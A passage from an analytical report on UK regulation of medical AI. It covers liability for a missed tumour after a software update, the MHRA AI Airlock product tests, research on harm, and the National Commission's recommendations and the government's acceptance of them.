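Ignoring the tool would not necessarily have protected her. The statement raises the possibility that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an AI system that is good at finding tumours. So a doctor may have to explain her decision whether she follows the software or does without it.

In another version of this case, the doctor took all reasonable care. The tool had been reliable for two years, the tumour was faint and nobody had told her about the update. Clyde & Co describe this as the more difficult situation, because the output was wrong but the doctor did not breach her duty, so the claim against her fails.

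The patient could then consider a claim against the hospital. An NHS trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, which means it cannot hand over responsibility for their care to a supplier. Clyde & Co think a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. This seems hard to reconcile with the previous point. The most likely explanation is that the patient still has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, but not necessarily the doctor. The trust may have failed to train its staff or to check the tool after the update.

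The patient's case would depend heavily on the trust's records. NHS Resolution advises organisations to log which version of each tool they used and when, to set thresholds for detecting drift, and to record why clinicians followed or overrode the AI. If the trust's figures showed more missed cancers from July and nobody acted, the patient would have a good case. If the trust never collected the figures, she would have to argue that a reasonable hospital would have collected them.

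She might also sue the manufacturer for negligence. The legal statement suggests that providing updates could help establish that the company behind an application owes a duty of care, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. But she would have to show that the company tested the June update carelessly, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

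Even if the patient proves carelessness, she must also prove causation, that is, that she would more likely than not have avoided the harm without the carelessness.

One way to do this is with statistics. Suppose the tool missed five cancers in every 100 before the update and 12 after it, including the five it would have missed before. Seven of the 12 misses are new, so the chance that the update explains this patient's missed tumour is seven in 12, or 58%, which in theory is just enough. If the misses had risen from five to only nine, the chance would be four in nine, or 44%, and she would fall short even though the update had plainly made the tool worse. A court might also be reluctant to decide her case on averages alone.

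A better way is to run the old version of the software on her X-ray. If it finds the tumour, she has strong evidence that the update was to blame. This is possible only if someone kept a working copy of the old version. Even then, a non-deterministic tool might find the tumour on one run and miss it on the next. Clyde & Co warn that a claim may be difficult if nobody can reproduce what proper use of the AI would have shown.

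The patient must then prove that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. She can meet the test if prompt treatment would have given her a 60% chance of avoiding the spread, but at 40% she would ordinarily fail, even though the delay took away a real chance. The courts sometimes accept a "material contribution" to damage instead, and the taskforce saw no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI.

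An injured patient can also bring a product liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. She has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

Her first problem is that AI supplied only as software may not count as a product. Clyde & Co think the taskforce's final statement still leaves this in doubt. The hospital received the tool as a download, so her claim could fail before anyone examines the tool's accuracy.

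If she gets past that, she has to prove the defect. Nobody expects a cancer detector to be perfect, so one missed tumour does not prove a defect. She would need to know how often the tool missed similar tumours and what miss rate people were entitled to expect. Drift makes this harder. If accuracy fell because the hospital bought new scanners, the software may be as safe as when the hospital received it, and the manufacturer will say the fault lies elsewhere. She then has to prove causation, which raises the same difficulties as before.

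Most patients will probably claim against the hospital trust. NHS Resolution thinks such claims are "far more likely" than claims against developers. The trust can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, through its contract or under a 1978 Act that lets those responsible for the same damage share the cost. If its contract is weak, the trust may have to pay for someone else's mistake.

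### Better guidance or a new law?

The companies at the techUK meeting preferred guidance, while participants at the Ada Lovelace Institute meeting said the existing frameworks were not designed for AI. Their positions overlapped somewhat, because ministers could take some of the practical steps from the second meeting without changing the law of negligence. Those steps included stronger duties for manufacturers, clearer contracts, better support for clinicians and more openness with patients.

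Others took firmer positions outside the meetings. *Closing the AI Liability Gap*, from Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, calls for reform so that liability rests with whoever has control. It argues that this would give developers a stronger reason to design safe products and make doctors more willing to use them. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reported Medical Protection's warning that the uncertain status of AI as a "product" leaves the NHS and its staff "unfairly exposed". Medical Protection has an obvious interest in moving costs away from doctors, which the companies have an interest in resisting.

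The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was much more confident in the existing law. It concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Victims still have remedies without legislation on AI, because negligence, contract and product liability apply.

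The taskforce is persuasive about negligence. Courts have applied the standard of reasonable care to many new technologies, and guidance can help them by establishing what a careful hospital does after a software update. But the people who wanted new legislation have the better argument on product liability, because MHRA guidance cannot make downloaded software a product under the 1987 Act or remove a patient's need to prove a defect.

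The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law for England and Wales, has come to a similar view. Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. On 8 October 2026 it opened a consultation, which runs until 14 January 2027. Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out provisional proposals that would change several steps of the missed tumour case:

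- Software and AI systems would count as products, however the customer receives them.
- Where the evidence was exceptionally difficult, a court could presume a defect unless the company proved otherwise.
- The law would be clearer about products that change substantially after supply.
- The final deadline for claims would move to 25 years for harm that stays hidden, which could matter to a patient whose cancer takes years to appear.

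The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act before these changes became law. Until then, patients and hospitals will depend on the existing law, so the companies' request for guidance is a reasonable first step, though a poor substitute for reform. The companies' proposal for built-in logging might help patients more than either guidance or reform, because a patient who can find out what the software did and which version did it has a much better chance of proving her case under any law.

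### The liability work after June

The UK government acknowledged in June that the earlier discussions had left it uncertain how responsibility is divided. The MHRA therefore began further sessions that month with the Professional Standards Authority and CERSI-AI, the research centre that Denniston heads. They invited professional regulators, defence organisations, and experts in law and ethics to test "emerging thinking" on professionals' liability. The commissioners also had a separate legal analysis under way, covering how existing UK law applies to manufacturers, developers, hospitals and clinicians, where causation is uncertain, and how this affects patients seeking compensation.

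The Authority had already considered some of this with the University of Bristol, in work separate from the June sessions. The Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an April report on that work, discusses whether responsibility lies with the professional, the employer, the developer or even the body that registers the professional.

Neither the legal analysis nor an account of the June sessions appears to have been published as a separate document. When the Commission reported in September, the Professional Standards Authority's *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026) described the PSA's work bringing regulators together and its research with Bristol, but mentioned no findings on liability. The analysis would still be worth publishing, because the taskforce's statement covers only England and Wales. A hospital in Glasgow or Belfast that buys the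 same X-ray tool has no equivalent guide to what happens when the tool misses a tumour.

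## What did product tests and research on harm add?

Most of the Commission's evidence came from people describing what they had seen, feared or wanted. The AI Airlock, the MHRA's supervised programme for trying out the device rules on AI, was the only strand of evidence that used real products. The Health Foundation reviewed research on the harm that medical AI can do.

The MHRA did not design the Airlock to answer the Commission's questions. The pilot ended in March 2025, six months before the government announced the Commission. The MHRA published the results on 16 October 2025, the day after the commissioners first met. Phase 2 ran alongside the Commission's work, but companies had applied to join it by mid-July 2025, before the Commission existed. By the end of October the agency was passing the pilot's findings to the Commission, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting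 a path for regulating AI* (2025).

### How a test runs

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes four steps for each product. In the orientation step, MHRA staff and the company study the product and the rules that apply to it. They then plan the tests together. Next, the company tests the product while officials search laws, standards and guidance for gaps. The last step is a review of the lessons.

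The tests use three settings. In a simulation workshop, experts discuss a product or an invented scenario. In virtual testing, the company runs its software on real or synthetic data, away from any hospital. In real-world testing, the software runs where it was designed to be used, or on data from there, but its output does not affect anyone's treatment.

The companies ran the tests themselves, and those doing virtual or real-world work had to bring their own data. In the pilot, MHRA staff did not review the products' technical files or see the test datasets. The results are therefore more like a company's own study, done with advice from the regulator, than an inspection. The companies were also unusually willing to be examined. About 40 applied to the pilot and 51 to Phase 2, and the MHRA favoured those ready to start.

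| Round | Product | What it does | Regulatory question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | AutoImpression (Philips) | Drafts the summary in a radiology report | Can AI write test data, and can another AI check it? |
| Pilot | SmartGuideline (AutoMedica) | Answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines | How can a company reduce invented and inconsistent answers? |
| Pilot | OncoFlow | Matches cancer patients' records to treatment guidelines | What explanations do users need, and do they cost accuracy? |
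| Pilot | FAMOS (Newton's Tree) | Monitors other companies' AI in hospitals | Can live monitoring reveal risks early? |
| Phase 2 | TORTUS | AI scribe | When does a scribe start to influence clinical decisions? |
| Phase 2 | Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Chat and monitoring for people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? |
| Phase 2 | Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How should monitoring and planned updates fit together? |
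| Phase 2 | Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye diseases | How can a company monitor a tool for rare diseases? |
| Phase 2 | DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions that may be cancer | How can a company find and fix poor results on some skin tones? |
| Phase 2 | PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer | Which measures of accuracy are appropriate? |
| Phase 2 | Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for several cancers | How should a company test and update the tool? |

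Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went through virtual and real-world tests in Phase 2, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The other four companies took part in workshops, where experts discussed their products but did not test them.

### One AI checking another

The first gap the MHRA reported concerns synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records. A company might use it because real examples of a rare condition are scarce or patient records are private. The 2002 Regulations do not specify whether such data can count as evidence that a product is safe.

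Philips used a language model to write 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, based on the format of real reports from an American hospital. A model then wrote a summary of each report, and another model scored the summaries. Two radiologists checked 70 of these assessments. Between them, they agreed with the accuracy scores 75% of the time and the completeness scores 65% of the time.

The judge tended to mark summaries too highly when they made recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery, which a radiologist would not normally suggest. The MHRA calls the underlying problem "circularity". If the model that writes a summary and the model that marks it have both learned to treat a certain shadow on the lung as harmless, the second will approve the first one's error. The pilot's data also overlapped, because the hospital records on which the synthetic reports were based had been part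 of a model's training data.

Human checking was also imperfect. When the two radiologists rated how closely 20 synthetic reports resembled the originals, the MHRA found no significant positive correlation between their scores. It suggested that the sample was too small or that the radiologists needed more training in scoring. Nobody tested whether AutoImpression's summaries were clinically correct, so the case provides useful evidence about the testing method but little about the product.

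NHS England's Phase 2 work on discharge summaries supported the same caution. The MHRA concluded that an AI judge was not enough on its own and that automatic scores could not replace checks by clinicians.

### Invented answers and changing answers

The MHRA's second gap is that standard methods of managing risk in medical devices were not written for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) or for outputs that vary when the input stays the same.

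AutoMedica designed SmartGuideline to look up passages in official guidelines and answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Doctors put clinical questions to SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which they were using. Reviewers checked 436 answers from each and found 23 hallucinations from ChatGPT-4o (5.3%) and none from SmartGuideline.

This is a large difference, but by a standard statistical rule, zero in 436 answers means the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. ChatGPT-4o is also now an old model, so its 5.3% is a poor guide to current chatbots.

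SmartGuideline's safety initially came with more unanswered questions. An early version failed to answer 8.5% of questions, while ChatGPT-4o answered all of them. The later version failed to answer 1.1%, close to ChatGPT-4o's 0.7%. Some failures depended on wording. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needed a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

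AutoMedica argued that these failures carried no clinical risk, because a doctor who gets no answer has no wrong advice to act on. That is mostly fair, since the doctor can see that the answer is missing and look elsewhere. But the company counted an omission only when the tool gave no answer at all. An answer that recommended a drug but left out an important warning would not have counted, and a doctor would be much less likely to notice the missing warning.

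To test consistency, AutoMedica asked 1,000 questions ten times each. The wording changed, but the answers were 94% and 97% similar in meaning on two automatic measures. These averages suggest that most answers were consistent, but they could hide a rare, dangerous change, such as a dose of 50mg instead of 5mg. AutoMedica postponed the same test on ChatGPT-4o because of the cost, so nobody knows how much of the consistency came from the company's design.

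The MHRA recommended that future guidance encourage techniques like this one. It also wanted more monitoring after sale, because tests before sale may miss rare hallucinations.

### What a scribe added to the notes

The company behind TORTUS, an AI scribe already used in the NHS, measured how often the scribe's notes "drifted" from recording a consultation into something that could influence care. It counted a note as having drifted if it contained a statement that nothing in the consultation supported and that could plausibly affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision.

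The company built a system that reran 580 real consultations in the background under different settings, without storing patients' data or changing the notes that doctors saw. With both safety features on, 20% of notes had drifted, compared with 39% with both off, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

In the company's tests on simulated consultations, for example, one note recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos, although the consultation did not support this. A doctor reading it later might be slower to suspect an asbestos-related disease. Another note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the doctor had not given.

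Most of the improvement came from a filter that checks each part of a note against the consultation. The other safety feature blocks improper instructions, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis. It worked well in simulated consultations, where the company had inserted such requests, but had no significant effect in real ones because doctors rarely typed them.

This result supports the commissioners' interest in checking products after sale, because the simulation had made one safety feature look more useful than it was. It also shows that a company can learn a lot from real consultations without letting the software affect anyone's care. A manufacturer could do the same before its product goes on sale.

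The 39% figure comes from using another language model to identify which unsupported statements could affect a decision, so the study has the weakness that the MHRA had identified in the Philips tests. TORTUS also compared versions of its own software with each other and did not compare its notes with ones that doctors had written. Doctors have to review each note before saving it, so some of the errors would never have reached a patient's record.

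It is uncertain how many errors they would catch. With the filter on, about 98.9% of the pieces of text in each note had support in the consultation. At that rate, if a note has 20 such pieces and errors fall at random, about one note in five will contain at least one unsupported piece. Experts at an MHRA workshop thought that users may check less carefully as they learn to trust a product, so the remaining errors could be harder to catch when a scribe is usually right.

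Some experts had already given a similar warning during the pilot. When the MHRA asked about hallucinations at an online workshop on 28 February 2025, they suggested sorting uses of language models into "no-go areas", "caution zones" and "safe zones". They put clinical notes in the caution zone, where people would need to supervise the software closely.

The MHRA's decision on scribes that only summarise came seven weeks after it published the Phase 2 findings. The decision rests on the manufacturer's intentions, so the findings do not contradict it, but they suggest that it left a real risk outside the device rules. In June, the MHRA recognised the wider problem and recommended that everyone involved consider how to make companies and hospitals accountable for products that are not devices.

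A related difficulty came up at Numan's workshop. Participants thought a company's wording and disclaimers mattered a great deal when they discussed products in the abstract, but they paid more attention to what a product did when they considered a specific one. General advice on diet seemed like wellness support to them, but a program that remembered someone's symptoms and explained their blood results seemed medical, even if the company had added each feature separately and none looked risky alone.

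### Explaining a recommendation

The 2002 Regulations do not mention explainability, which is how well people can understand why a system produced a result. OncoFlow tested this gap, the third in the pilot, with software that prepares breast cancer cases for the meetings where specialists agree on treatment.

OncoFlow expected simple, rule-based software to be easier to explain and language models to perform better. It tested both on 12,000 reports from Barts Health, a London hospital trust. The rule-based software performed too poorly to be a realistic choice, while the best language model extracted the right information up to 90% of the time. The company then used statistical tools to show which facts had most influenced the output, such as whether the cancer had spread.

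In a survey of 16 clinicians, 12 called it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and only one would accept a recommendation without any explanation. Seven preferred a full account of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a short summary. The sample is tiny, but it shows that one standard explanation would not suit everybody.

Explanations also do not correct a false recommendation, and a well-presented one could make it more convincing. The MHRA called OncoFlow's 3.4% hallucination rate low, but this is about one in 30. The agency also noted that hospitals already use many devices that nobody can fully explain, including some in high-risk settings. It therefore favoured requirements that depend on the product's risk and on who needs the explanation, which seems more practical than requiring every AI tool to be fully explainable.

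### Monitoring the software and its users

The fourth gap is in monitoring AI tools once they are in use. Newton's Tree tested FAMOS, a dashboard that tracks the quality of the images going into an AI tool, changes in the tool's results and how often staff agree with it. Readers at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow reviewed 180 chest X-ray reports with AI.

Readers' agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The four Glasgow readers were trainees and did some of their sessions at night or early in the morning. The Leeds readers were three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working normal daytime hours. The difference fits the concern about automation bias that clinicians had raised with the Commission.

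However, the MHRA claimed more in its summary than the results support. It wrote that the pilot had found "a pattern of over-reliance" and named fatigue and inexperience among the causes. According to the detailed account, the trend only "may suggest" automation bias, and a single reader could have produced much of it. Readers' experience and working hours varied together, so the study could not separate their effects. The interim results also do not show whether the readers were agreeing with wrong answers. Trainees may be behaving sensibly if they agree with a tool more often after learning that it is usually right.

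The dashboard showed that a hospital can notice such a trend quickly, but it is harder to decide when to act on one and who should act. The MHRA found that a change can be statistically detectable without mattering to patients. A network that scans a million people could detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.8%, which might make little difference to patients' care. A clinic using Eye2Gene on 20 patients a year could easily miss a fall from 90% to 80%, because that is only two more errors a year.

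Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If a skin cancer tool is right for 95% of patients with light skin and 70% of those with dark skin, and only one patient in 20 has dark skin, its overall accuracy is still about 94%. DeepX explored whether a manufacturer could agree in advance on how it would correct such a gap. Workshop participants asked whether data from other countries could help, and how to improve results for one group without making them worse for another.

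The correct answer used to test a tool is sometimes uncertain. Octopath reported that its software found 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did, and a separate staining test suggested that many of the extra cells were real. The usual comparison treats the pathologists' count as correct and every extra cell as a mistake, so a regulator relying on it could penalise a tool for being better than the experts.

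The MHRA concluded that the existing framework needed clearer guidance and, in some areas, new law. This was less than the "complete overhaul" that many members of the public had chosen. But the Airlock could not fairly compare the two options, because it examined how products fit the existing rules and did not try out a replacement.

### What counts as harm?

The Airlock ran its tests separately from patients' treatment, so it could find errors but not show how often they hurt anyone. The Health Foundation looked for this evidence in a rapid review in February and March 2026. Its researchers found 267 records, included 16 studies and interviewed four experts.

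The research described harm to individuals, communities and society. The harm could be clinical, such as a wrong diagnosis, or psychological, such as a patient's loss of trust or control over their care. It could also affect the health system, for example if software directs money or staff to the wrong place. Some risks, including bias and breaches of privacy, also arise with other health technologies, while others, such as hallucinations and systems whose behaviour changes over time, are more specific to AI.

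Several frameworks for classifying these harms already exist, including the Health AI Risks Taxonomy. The researchers found them useful but incomplete, and judged that none fully met a regulator's needs. The frameworks were weakest at ranking risks by importance. A list may include both a missed cancer and a patient's loss of confidence in their doctor without helping an official decide where to send an inspector.

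The most important finding was that there is little evidence of harm from real use. Harm may be more common than this suggests, because hospitals may not recognise it and, as the Commission had already heard, the Yellow Card scheme receives few reports about AI.

The shortage is a serious problem for rules meant to be proportionate to risk, because risk depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. AutoMedica's tests are an example of how people estimate risk despite the shortage. The company multiplied a score for likelihood by a score for severity, which gave ChatGPT-4o a total of 9 and SmartGuideline a total of 2. The likelihood scores came from counting errors in test answers, but the severity scores were judgements about what might happen, since no patient had been treated on the basis of those answers.

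A rough calculation for scribes shows how much the missing evidence matters. Suppose doctors use a scribe in a million consultations and, as in the TORTUS tests, 20% of the notes contain an unsupported statement that could affect care. If doctors catch 95% of these notes and one in 1,000 of the rest leads to harm, ten patients are harmed. If doctors catch only half and one in 100 of the rest leads to harm, 1,000 patients are harmed. All the figures except the 20% are invented, but the available research cannot rule out either result. Light rules might be reasonable if ten patients were harmed, but they would be hard to defend if 1,000 were.

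Regulators cannot wait for perfect evidence, because much of it can only come from using the products. But they can treat a risk class as provisional and require companies and hospitals to collect the information needed to check whether the class is right. They can also be stricter at the start where a mistake would be severe and hard to notice, as with a missed cancer.

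## How far did the final report follow the remit and the evidence?

The Commission responded to the shortage of evidence by proposing to gather more while hospitals were already using the products. In its final report, it recommended allowing new AI into the NHS early, under supervision, and monitoring it for as long as it stayed in use.

The 44 recommendations fall into three chapters, which cover product regulation, the responsibilities of the whole health system, and trust and transparency. MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) gives the central conclusion, that regulation must become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". On products, the Commission wanted changes to what counts as a medical device, how regulators sort devices by risk and how companies may alter them after approval. It wanted hospitals and manufacturers to divide their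 duties by contract, and hospitals to have a toolkit for judging whether they were ready for AI. It also wanted patients to know more about the AI used in their care, and companies to have a predictable way of consulting regulators early.

### The four recommendations the MHRA put first

The best-known idea is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compared to a learner driver's L-plates. A company with a new model would first get permission for limited use, under close supervision and tight restrictions. If the model proved safe and effective, the company would get fuller authorisation. According to HTN, the first stage could take place at hospitals able to show they were ready for AI, which would apply extra risk controls and help gather the evidence for full approval.

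The first stage has to include enough patients to show how often a tool misses cancers. If three hospitals tried a new X-ray tool for six months and saw 40 patients with lung cancer, the tool would miss about two of the cancers at a 5% miss rate and about four at a 10% rate. That difference is too small to distinguish the two rates reliably. With 400 cancers, the tool would miss about 20 or about 40, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But ten times as many patients with cancer would then have depended on a tool without full approval, and some of the misses would be discovered only months later.

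The second recommendation is continuous monitoring. Companies would report more regularly on how their devices perform and have a set process for telling the MHRA when a device is getting worse. The Commission also wanted to improve the Yellow Card scheme and how organisations share information about problems.

Third, anyone should be able to look up an AI device and find out about its safety, including any incidents. The MHRA wants to build on its interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects people have reported for each medicine. A search page would need to show how much hospitals use each product, because the number of reports alone can mislead. If one tool has 30 reports from three million scans and another has three from 30,000, the second looks safer on a simple count but has ten times the rate of reports. As the MHRA described it, the search would cover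 only medical devices, so a patient might find nothing about the AI scribe that wrote up her appointment.

The last of the four is stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that break the law. In the published evidence, the trade association ABHI had asked for this, and most of the public had preferred strict rules to encouraging AI companies. The recommendation fits these views, but they don't show that fines in particular would work.

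### How strict should the rules be?

The first area of the remit was how to make the rules safe, fast and trusted. In the Call for Evidence, most respondents from the public had called the existing rules loose, while most from industry had called them restrictive.

The Commission gave each side part of what it wanted by recommending easier market entry for new products and stricter oversight afterwards. Flashman (2026), writing for the charity Patient Safety Learning, described this as a "rebalancing of evidence towards the post-market phase". Companies could sell products earlier, but they would have to report more and could be fined. Patients would therefore get new tools sooner, with less evidence behind them when they are treated, although most people in the Health Foundation's survey had put evidence ahead of speed.

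The compromise is defensible, because a patient may be safer with a new tool that three well-prepared hospitals are watching closely than with a fully certified one that nobody is monitoring. But participants in the public workshops wanted speed only once accuracy and oversight were assured. A supervised stage provides oversight but can't assure accuracy, because one of its purposes is to measure it.

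Staged authorisation also has the weakest published evidence of the major recommendations. In March the commissioners were divided over earlier access for well-prepared hospitals, yet six months later the MHRA led its announcement with a very similar proposal. The commissioners may have had good reasons for supporting it, but none of their published studies compared supervised early use with ordinary approval. A more cautious first stage could copy the Airlock's background tests on the TORTUS scribe.

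The Commission leaned towards more checks on low-risk products. It found that many companies classify their own AI products as class I, which leaves regulators and patients with little understanding of the risks and benefits. It thought some of these products might need more than self-registration before use. This view is well supported, because BCS and the College of GPs had both raised the problem of products that receive no outside assessment.

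The recommendation fits poorly with the MHRA's decision, six weeks earlier, that scribes which only summarise are not medical devices. The Commission also recommended updating the definition of a medical device. A new definition could confirm or reverse that decision, and the Commission left the MHRA to work out which.

### When people use a product for something else

The MHRA had also asked whether people use products for their intended purpose. The evidence the Commission had on this contained more concerns than measurements. The Commission mainly responded with the proposed new definition, design that takes account of how people work, and clearer information for users.

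Neil Lawrence, the commissioner who chaired the technology group, told the MHRA that regulators had to be honest about the uncertainties in AI, so that patients and clinicians could judge when to question its output. Such honesty would help a careful doctor with time to think more than one in a hurry.

Better information also does little when a doctor types a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot, which device law does not cover. Ministers could change the definition of a medical device to include uses that a company can easily predict, whatever the company says its product is for. A company such as OpenAI might then have to gather clinical evidence for a very wide range of health questions, or stop its chatbot from answering them in Britain. If ministers keep the present definition, the chatbot stays outside the rules however many doctors rely on it. The Commission calls for clarity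 but does not choose between these options, and the MHRA will have to face the choice when it consults on the definition.

### Checks before and after sale

The recommendations match the evidence most closely on monitoring. Respondents to the Call for Evidence, clinicians and companies had all found the existing arrangements inadequate, and the Airlock had shown that closer monitoring was feasible. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, was "particularly pleased" with this part of the report and said that getting monitoring right would give doctors the confidence to use AI.

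The Commission also addressed products that change after approval. It argued that models often need updates to stay safe, and that the current rules do not make updating easy. It wanted regulators to be able to authorise changes in advance, a reform the MHRA had already drafted.

It is harder to say how much monitoring is enough. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Satya Raghuvanshi of Accurx, which makes a scribe, said that the company checks a random sample of notes every month and that this was the kind of standard the Commission was calling for. He did not give the sample size. If one note in 100 contains a serious error, a check of 100 notes has a 37% chance of finding none. A check of 500 would almost certainly find at least one, but someone would have to read five times as many notes. A rule that requires only "continuous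 monitoring" could allow either sample size.

Hospitals would have to do some of this work, but clinicians had said they lacked the staff. The Commission responded with the readiness toolkit and a shared collection of good practice, which hospitals could use in return for contributing their own methods. This would save people from solving the same problem repeatedly, but it would help small hospitals less, because they may have little to contribute and nobody free to apply what they learn. Regulation alone could not provide the necessary infrastructure. Jennifer Dixon, the commissioner who runs the Health Foundation, told Healthcare Management that policymakers now had to strengthen it.

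### Several regulators, one patient

The Commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model" to address the overlap between different kinds of regulation. Manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have their own duties. Contracts would record which risk controls the hospital and the manufacturer had each agreed to provide.

This responds to the complaint that regulation is fragmented. It could also prevent some accidents, for example if a contract makes clear that the hospital must test a scribe again after every update. But the scribe could still leave out a penicillin allergy without anyone noticing, because a list of separate duties does not necessarily make anyone responsible for checking the whole route from the consultation to the prescription.

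Many of the details now depend on bodies outside the MHRA. Caroline Corby, who chairs the Professional Standards Authority, welcomed the report and said the Authority would consider how to build on its existing work with professional regulators. Staged authorisation also makes the HRA's question about what counts as research more pressing, because giving patients a new tool to find out how well it works looks a lot like research. If it counts as research, it will normally need an ethics review and often the patients' consent.

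The HRA's chief executive, Matt Westmore, did not say that the report had resolved this. In the HRA's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), he promised to keep working with the MHRA so that research governance stays "clear, proportionate and connected". Officials will probably have to decide before the first hospital begins a supervised stage.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

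People most needed an answer on liability, and the Commission gave only a partial one. According to Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, it recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink". The Commission also said that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. Companies and lawyers had made similar points.

One of its remedies was the contract between the hospital and the manufacturer, which could keep frontline staff from carrying "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A good contract might let a hospital recover compensation from the company whose update caused a missed tumour. But the patient is not a party to the contract, so it does not make her claim much easier. A small hospital may also have to accept whatever terms a large technology company offers.

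The Commission's other main proposal was for the Department of Health and Social Care to bring together health organisations from across the UK to work to ensure that patients have access to redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". This wording is close to the ordinary test for negligence. It would cover a patient whose hospital ignored warnings that its X-ray tool was getting worse. But it does not obviously cover the case that existing law handled worst, where the software missed a patient's tumour even though her doctor and hospital both took proper care.

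Product liability law might help that second patient, but Townley told Healthcare Management it was "disappointing" that the Commission had made no specific recommendations on updating that law. The Commission's evidence gave it grounds to go further, since most of the public had called liability law unfit for AI. The companies had preferred guidance to a change in the law, and the Commission's final position was closer to theirs than to the public's.

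The National Commission had good reason for restraint. The Law Commission, which has far more expertise in this area, was already reviewing the Consumer Protection Act and published its proposals four weeks after the final report. Ministers would not have welcomed two competing schemes. Even so, the National Commission could have supported treating downloaded software as a product, the narrow change that mattered most to patients. Doctors, patients and hospitals had given it a year of evidence about how the uncertainty affects care, and a recommendation based on that evidence would have helped the Law Commission.

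### What happened to the public's demands?

Henrietta Hughes, the deputy chair, told the MHRA that patients wanted to know when AI is used, wanted it to support clinicians rather than replace them, and wanted clear accountability if something goes wrong. She said, "That's exactly what our recommendations deliver," but this overstates what they deliver, most obviously on accountability.

The Commission took up the demand that patients be told about AI, but in a weaker form. The MHRA describes a "new expectation to be informed" and a "proportionate approach" to meeting it. Most people in the King's College London survey had also wanted to be able to opt out, which the MHRA's announcement does not mention. A proportionate approach might mean that a doctor talks to the patient before switching on an AI scribe, while a notice on a website covers software that sorts X-rays. Patients might still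 have no right to refuse either.

How well the report followed the evidence on human oversight is harder to judge. Every study had found strong support for it, yet none of the four recommendations that the MHRA put first is about people checking AI's decisions. Staged authorisation includes supervision at the beginning, but, like L-plates, this stage is meant to be temporary. If a tool that has done well can work with less supervision, patients may lose the check they cared about most. The rules for fuller authorisation will have to specify which human checks remain.

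The Commission met the demand for fairness more fully. It treated health equity as part of a product's safety and performance, so a skin cancer tool that works badly on dark skin would count as unsafe for patients with dark skin, even if it performs well on average. In their foreword, published by the MHRA, Denniston and Hughes asked people to view "every single one" of the recommendations in terms of its effect on inequality. The Professional Standards Authority, the Faculty of Public Health and workshop participants had all pressed for something like this. To have much effect, the principle will need to become a test that a company can fail, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of patients.

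In the foreword, Denniston and Hughes wrote that they had heard "not a debate about whether AI should be used in healthcare" but one about how. That fits poorly with the King's College London survey, in which the public was evenly divided on using AI to help with clinical decisions. Many of the opponents might accept AI with better safeguards, but people still disagree about whether to use it.

Most published reactions were favourable. The safety investigator HSSIB described the recommendations as "shaped by evidence, expertise and extensive engagement". None of the outside organisations quoted in the MHRA's announcement represents patients. Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, published its own response the next day, according to a hospital library's copy of the announcement.

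### The government accepts everything

On 6 October 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations, named its first priorities and set out initial next steps for each one. In a press release quoted in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (Bone, 2026), it said this committed the UK to "developing a world-leading agile approach" to regulating AI devices. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Denniston said he was "delighted" and that Hughes also welcomed the decision.

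Some of the government's commitments were firmer than others. The Commission had recommended that the MHRA introduce staged authorisation, but Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reported that the government's priorities included exploring it. Ministers could therefore explore the idea, decide against it and still say that they had followed up the recommendation.

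The table lists the main next steps and the changes in law they would probably require. Guidance and trials can go ahead under existing powers, but any change to the 2002 Regulations needs legislation.

| Subject | Next step | Would it need a change in the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Which products are devices, and their risk class | Consultation starting in 2027 | Yes, if the definition or the classes change |
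| Changes to AI devices after approval | Draft guidance by December 2026 | Not for guidance; yes for the planned amendment to the Regulations |
| Monitoring after sale | Phase 3 of the AI Airlock | Not for the tests; yes for new duties on manufacturers |
| Staged authorisation | Exploring possible routes | Probably, because the Regulations have no such stage |

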